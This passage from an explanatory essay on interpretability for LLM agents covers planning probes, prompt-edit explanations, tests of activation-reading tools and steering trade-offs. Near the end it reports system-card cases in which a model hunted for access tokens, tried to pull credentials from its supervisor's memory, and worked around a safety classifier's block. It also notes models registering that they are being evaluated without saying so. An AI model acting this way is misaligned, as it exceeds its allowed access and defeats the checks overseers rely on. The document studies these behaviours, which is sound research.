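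When the researchers repeatedly erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for the player's moves produced the intended action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had picked up some channels that only correlated with the plan.

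This worked because Sokoban has a fixed state space. Every level uses the same kind of grid, and the network has a place for each square, so "a box will leave this square to the right" has the same meaning and the same place in the network in every level. The game also has no randomness, so researchers can restart a level, change only the activations and attribute any difference to that change. Because the goal is known, they can also design levels with two solutions and say in advance which one the network should prefer.

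A web agent has none of these advantages. No fixed part of its network represents the button it will click in three steps, the website may change overnight, and many different sequences of clicks can complete a task. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The web agent also had much less opportunity to carry a plan from step to step. The Sokoban network passes its internal state directly to the next move, whereas the web agent's scaffold built a new prompt each time from the task, the page and at most three earlier steps. The agent could therefore carry a plan forward only through that text or the page itself. This limits what an agent can plan silently, and an investigator can edit the text.

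### Errors in the output and errors in the strategy

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues built on the same experiments, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something wrong at one point, such as an element name with a missing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, each output may look fine, but the agent has made a wrong decision or gradually drifted from its task over a series of decisions. The paper's example is an agent that was asked for a footballer's statistics from ESPN's website and went to Wikipedia instead.

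The invoice assistant dropping a digit from an account number is a surface-level failure, while opening invoice 398 and then correctly saving, checking and paying the amount on it is a trajectory-level failure. Circuit-finding methods suit the dropped digit because an investigator knows which token is wrong. But at the `pay` call for invoice 398, they would show how the model correctly copied an amount from its notes.

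Part of the cause may also lie outside the model. Aghzal and colleagues point out that the same computation can succeed before a website is updated and fail afterwards. Studying the model's activations alone cannot explain that difference.

They accept that some failures fall between the two kinds, and their own case may be one of them. They treat the invented page elements as trajectory-level failures because the model has committed to a strategy that doesn't suit the site. Yet a single prompt may be enough to produce the error. In the experiment that deleted the chosen action at the start, the rate of invalid actions fell by 8.5 and 6.7 percentage points at the next two steps, then rose by 12.1 at the third. These mixed results don't clearly show that earlier steps cause later errors. The study shows how hard it is to explain one decision in a messy setting, but it is less informative about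 decisions that do build up over a run.

### Benchmarks, features and commitments

Aghzal and colleagues propose benchmarks in which researchers know the cause of each failure. Without such benchmarks, nobody can tell whether a proposed explanation is right. The web study, for example, had no record of which input the agent had relied on.

Researchers could create such a record by training a known habit into a model, such as opening the first file in a list, and then seeing whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the habit can find it. But planted habits may be simpler than natural ones. A benchmark also needs an environment that can be reset exactly, which would make it more like Sokoban than the web.

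Another proposal, which some researchers have started to carry out, is to train sparse autoencoders on agents' own runs. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains them on complete runs of models that turn images and instructions into actions, and labels each run with its outcome. Some features were selectively associated with one type of failure, which the paper calls state hallucination, and others with clean successes. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses agents that put shapes into buckets. Its autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the agent's activations and also to predict the agent's preferences among actions, which makes it more likely to keep information relevant to behaviour. The researchers can then compare its features with known concepts, such as the chosen bucket.

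Features like these address the mismatch between ordinary text and agent runs. But they may accompany a failure without causing it, and an investigator would have to change them to tell. Training on agent data also doesn't ensure that a feature means the same thing at step 60 as it did at step 3. Lampinen and colleagues warn that people usually interpret sparse autoencoders on the assumption that a feature's meaning stays the same.

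Sparse autoencoders can also be used without the agent's activations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) feeds the text of agents' runs to a separate language model and uses that model's features as tags to see which behaviours become more common during training. This can summarise far more text than a person could read, but it describes what the agents wrote, not how they computed it.

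The remaining proposal is to track an agent's commitments over time, so that an investigator could see when it stopped considering alternatives. Building on the Sokoban work, one could collect many finished runs of the invoice assistant, label each with the invoice it eventually paid, and train a probe to predict that invoice from the activations at every earlier step. If the prediction changed to 398 at step 2, before the assistant opened any file, the investigator would have reason to suspect the order of the search results. If it changed only at step 4, when the assistant saved the amount to its notes, the investigator would have reason to suspect the notes.

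The invoices differ from run to run, so the label would have to be something general, such as whether the assistant pays the first invoice in the list or the newest. An investigator would also need to test the probe separately at each step, since a direction that works at step 2 may represent something else at step 8. The probe might detect only that a wrong payment has become likely, as the early probe in the web study may have done. To check, the investigator could continue the run many times from each step and count how often it ends with the assistant paying invoice 398. This takes many replays but no access to activations, and a probe that agreed with the counts could then replace them on new runs.

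## Testing whether an internal explanation adds anything

Suppose a company builds a probe that predicts at step 2 which invoice the assistant will pay. The probe is worth the extra work only if it provides information the company couldn't get from the transcript, the log of tool calls, or a few replays with the search results in a different order.

People hope to gain four things from studying a model's internals, and each calls for a different test.

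| Hoped-for benefit | Test |
|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Compare the probe with a monitor that reads only the transcript up to the same step |
| A true cause | Use the explanation to predict what a new change will do, then make the change |
| A targeted correction | Intervene, and count both the errors fixed and the good actions spoiled |
| Better design | Change the scaffold or the training accordingly, and see whether the agent improves on other tasks |

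An accurate explanation can still fail these tests. For example, a probe might detect every upcoming payment, but only one token before the model writes `pay`. A program that monitors tool calls could stop the same payments without the probe. A method that passes should be tested again with other prompts, tools or models.

### Explaining behaviour by editing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the second test on more than a thousand cases in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model and explains it by editing the prompt. It works in four steps.

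1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. About nine-tenths of the prompts are real conversations between people and chatbots, and the rest involve tools or standing instructions.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent running on Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers for each edit. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer, which shows how much each edit changed the behaviour.
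4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the parameter names, `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. The error occurred in 1 of 30 answers when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, and in 57% when they were named `upper` and `lower`. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%. Gemma evidently relied more on the names than on the arithmetic.

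In a case similar to the failed invoice run, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning described the show as a big hit. But the show was also first in the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

The researchers used only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of CHIVE's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if at most 15. The wide gap between these thresholds reduces the number of labels that chance could have decided. Each investigation cost about two dollars, excluding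 the compute for running the model under study.

### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each transcript and estimate the probability that a claim was true. In other versions of the test, Opus could call one of three tools up to five times.

- An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about activations it receives as input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training them on about a million examples.
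- A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic trains the parts together, so a description scores well if it allows a close reconstruction.
- A sparse autoencoder gave Opus a short label for each of the most active features in an activation.

Opus could read activations but not change them. Editing the prompt would have given it the answer, and steering or patching might have come close.

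None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, along with results for two other models in Opus's role.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

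The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings to make each tool more useful.

The tools did change Opus's verdict on roughly one claim in ten, sometimes for the better. In one case, a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would stop recommending models that can't write if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, Opus put the probability at 0.50. It lowered its estimate to 0.25 because the autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write from models that can't. Opus was right to lower it, since Gemma kept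 recommending models that can't write.

In another case, the autoencoder misled Opus about why an agent chose an argument. Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and it called the tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the default value from the description of a different tool. Opus suspected this from the transcript, but the autoencoder kept describing lists of famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer. Opus then wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

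The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most of that information was already in the transcript. The tools mainly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect.

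The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where investigators looked for a habit that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted habit shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations reveals little. Benchmarks built on planted habits may therefore make these tools look more useful than they are.

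### How far the result reaches

The researchers needed behaviours with known causes, so they studied ones that a prompt edit can change. This choice favours a careful reader of the transcript. They also acknowledge that most of these behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. In system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, the same tools are used to study more elaborate behaviours, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. A model may represent these more clearly, but the tools' failure on the simple cases is discouraging.

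The test also covered single answers of at most 500 tokens, so it provides little evidence about decisions that build up over a run. It excluded steering and patching, and did not include circuit-tracing tools. Nobody knows what score a perfect tool would reach, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum post about CHIVE, one of the researchers says they had thought the tools might help here but expected them to help more when experiments on the prompt are hard to do. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone because it suspects a test, but never write that suspicion down. Checking this would require a scenario that looks real and gives the model a chance to do serious harm, which is difficult to build. Another example is an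 answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice, but which the model itself represents as flawed.

Some evidence suggests that the tools find things in such cases. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a natural-language autoencoder indicated that Claude had registered it was being evaluated. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. Claude's text mentioned being evaluated much less often than the autoencoder indicated. One would expect the contrast between tests and real use if the readings were accurate.

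One would expect the same result if the tool were reacting to the look of a benchmark problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can answer by reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and then reasoning about that text. A reader without access to the activations might also guess that the problem came from a test, so measuring what the activations add would require giving such a reader the same prompts and comparing the answers. The wording of the question can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks oracles whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats each question with the two options reversed in case the oracle favours the later one.

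Language models can sometimes guess the cause of a behaviour without an internal explanation. This weakens another argument for the tools, that they suggest ideas to test even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. If that is typical, investigators rarely lack hypotheses and mostly need help choosing between them.

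### Can a model learn to predict itself?

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They showed each model its own transcripts and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether a certain edit would change its behaviour.

Both improved substantially, including on transcripts from a different source and on planted hints, which were not part of the training. On new CHIVE claims, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Their yes-or-no answers were weaker. The larger model identified only 11% of the cases in which removing a user's opinion would have changed its verdict on a moral question.

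The models do not seem to have learned to introspect. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse also held. Both had presumably learned from the data how Qwen tends to behave. Training the models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they made strong readers worse at predicting what an edit would do.

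### An agent's misconduct, seen from inside

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases from Claude Code, both involving early versions of the model. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had done it before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

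The commands alone establish the misconduct. The activations were meant to show how the model viewed its actions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and a tool that puts activations into words described the attempt as "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model was aware its actions might be unsafe, but reports no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

Even the weaker conclusion needs care. Reading another program's memory is risky no matter who does it, so a feature for risk might be responding to the commands themselves. Anthropic had this problem when it used features to flag suspicious training transcripts, and had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept.

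In the second case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model wrote that the classifier was right. It then left the flag out, but built in a place for it and added a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the script. The classifier blocked this too, and the model gave up and wrote a clean script.

Here the activations did add something, because features for evasion and secrecy were active even though the plan mentioned neither. But the verbal descriptions presented the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic reconciles the two by saying that the model represented that it was getting round a check but did not regard this as wrong. That is plausible, but a reader could have reached the same explanation from the transcript, where the model first agreed with the block and then openly planned a way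 round it.

In their blog post on CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss claims such as that a model viewed its bypass as legitimate. This claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it viewed the bypass as forbidden. One could test that by adding a sentence to the classifier's message saying that the block also covers workarounds, then resampling from that point. They add that most case studies in system cards include no comparison with someone who read only the transcript, and that causal claims based on these tools are for now only "suggestive evidence".

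By June 2026, Anthropic stated this more firmly, writing that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. This could be true even if the awareness did not influence the actions. In the Mythos Preview tests, features related to transgression made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others.

The same system card contains stronger evidence about causes. Researchers cut real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete, and let the model continue while they steered it with vectors for emotions and traits. Vectors for calm emotions like "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and behave more destructively. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for traits like "cautious" and "perfectionist". Few people reading the transcripts would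 have guessed that a calmer model does more damage. The finding also suggests making the agent deliberate before it does anything irreversible, though a line in its standing instructions might achieve that as well as a vector would.

### Findings that someone can act on

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue for judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They call a finding actionable if it guides a decision outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made. They rate the work on how concretely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested.

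They want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as prompting and further training, and not only with one another. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where ordinary methods often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Researchers should also check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact and that a finding holds for other models and inputs. Several results look weaker by this standard. For instance, probes found the failing step of a run better than the small models they were applied to, but no better than a large model with a plain prompt.

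One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every study to have an immediate application. Early work described feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory without recommending any particular action, but it later led to methods for editing facts in a model.

A more serious worry is that usefulness and truth don't always go together. A vector may reduce errors even if the researchers are wrong about what it represents, and a correct account of a circuit may not suggest any action. A correction that works may be enough for an agent in daily use, but an investigator who has to explain why a payment went wrong needs a true account.

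### When steering does more harm than good

Counting side effects can reverse the verdict on a correction. Suppose steering is always on, fixes a share $c$ of the actions that would have been wrong, and spoils a share $s$ of those that would have been right. An error rate of $e$ then becomes

$$e' = (1 - c)\,e + s\,(1 - e).$$

Aghzal and colleagues' best steering vector for their web agent fixed about 85% of invalid actions and made 7% of valid ones invalid. The agent's error rate was 32.6%, so steering should reduce it to $0.15 \times 0.326 + 0.07 \times 0.674 \approx 9.6\%$. For an agent with an error rate of only 5%, the same vector would raise the rate to $0.15 \times 0.05 + 0.07 \times 0.95 \approx 7.4\%$. If errors are independent, the chance of completing ten steps without one would fall from 60% to 46%.

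Steering breaks even when it fixes as many actions as it spoils, which happens at

$$e^* = \frac{s}{c + s} = \frac{0.07}{0.92} \approx 7.6\%.$$

As models improve, a vector that once helped can therefore start to do harm. The break-even error rate also changes with the setting. With a different prompt format, the web agent's vector fixed only 58% of errors and still spoiled 7% of valid actions, so steering helps only if the agent's error rate is above 10.8%. Steering would help an agent with a 9% error rate in the first format but harm it in the second.

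This calculation weights all errors equally. If an invalid click wastes one step but a spoiled action sends money to the wrong account, the spoiled action should count for more. Counting it ten times as heavily moves the break-even point to 45%, so steering would not be worthwhile even at the web agent's original error rate.

A probe could limit the damage by switching steering on only when an error seems likely. Suppose it flags a share $t$ of the coming errors and a share $f$ of the valid actions. Then

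$$e' = (1 - tc)\,e + fs\,(1 - e).$$

With an invented probe that flags 80% of errors and 20% of valid actions, the results would be:

| Error rate without steering | Steering always on | Steering switched on by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| 32.6% | 9.6% | 11.4% |

The break-even point falls to about 2%. The probe helps the better agent, but the worse agent does better with steering always on, because the probe misses a fifth of that agent's many errors. The two approaches are equal at an error rate of about 25%. This assumes that steering works as well on flagged actions as on others. Steering may spoil more of the valid actions that a probe mistakes for errors, since those are probably the borderline cases.

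For the web agent, ordinary code would be better than any probe at deciding when to steer. A program can compare each action with the list of available ones and steer only when the model has to replace an invalid action. If steering still fixed 85% of the errors, it would cut the error rate from 32.6% to 4.9% without changing any valid actions. But steering would also have to work better than simply telling the model that its action was not on the list and letting it try again. A probe is more useful when there is no list to check against, such as when the assistant calls the right tool with the wrong invoice.
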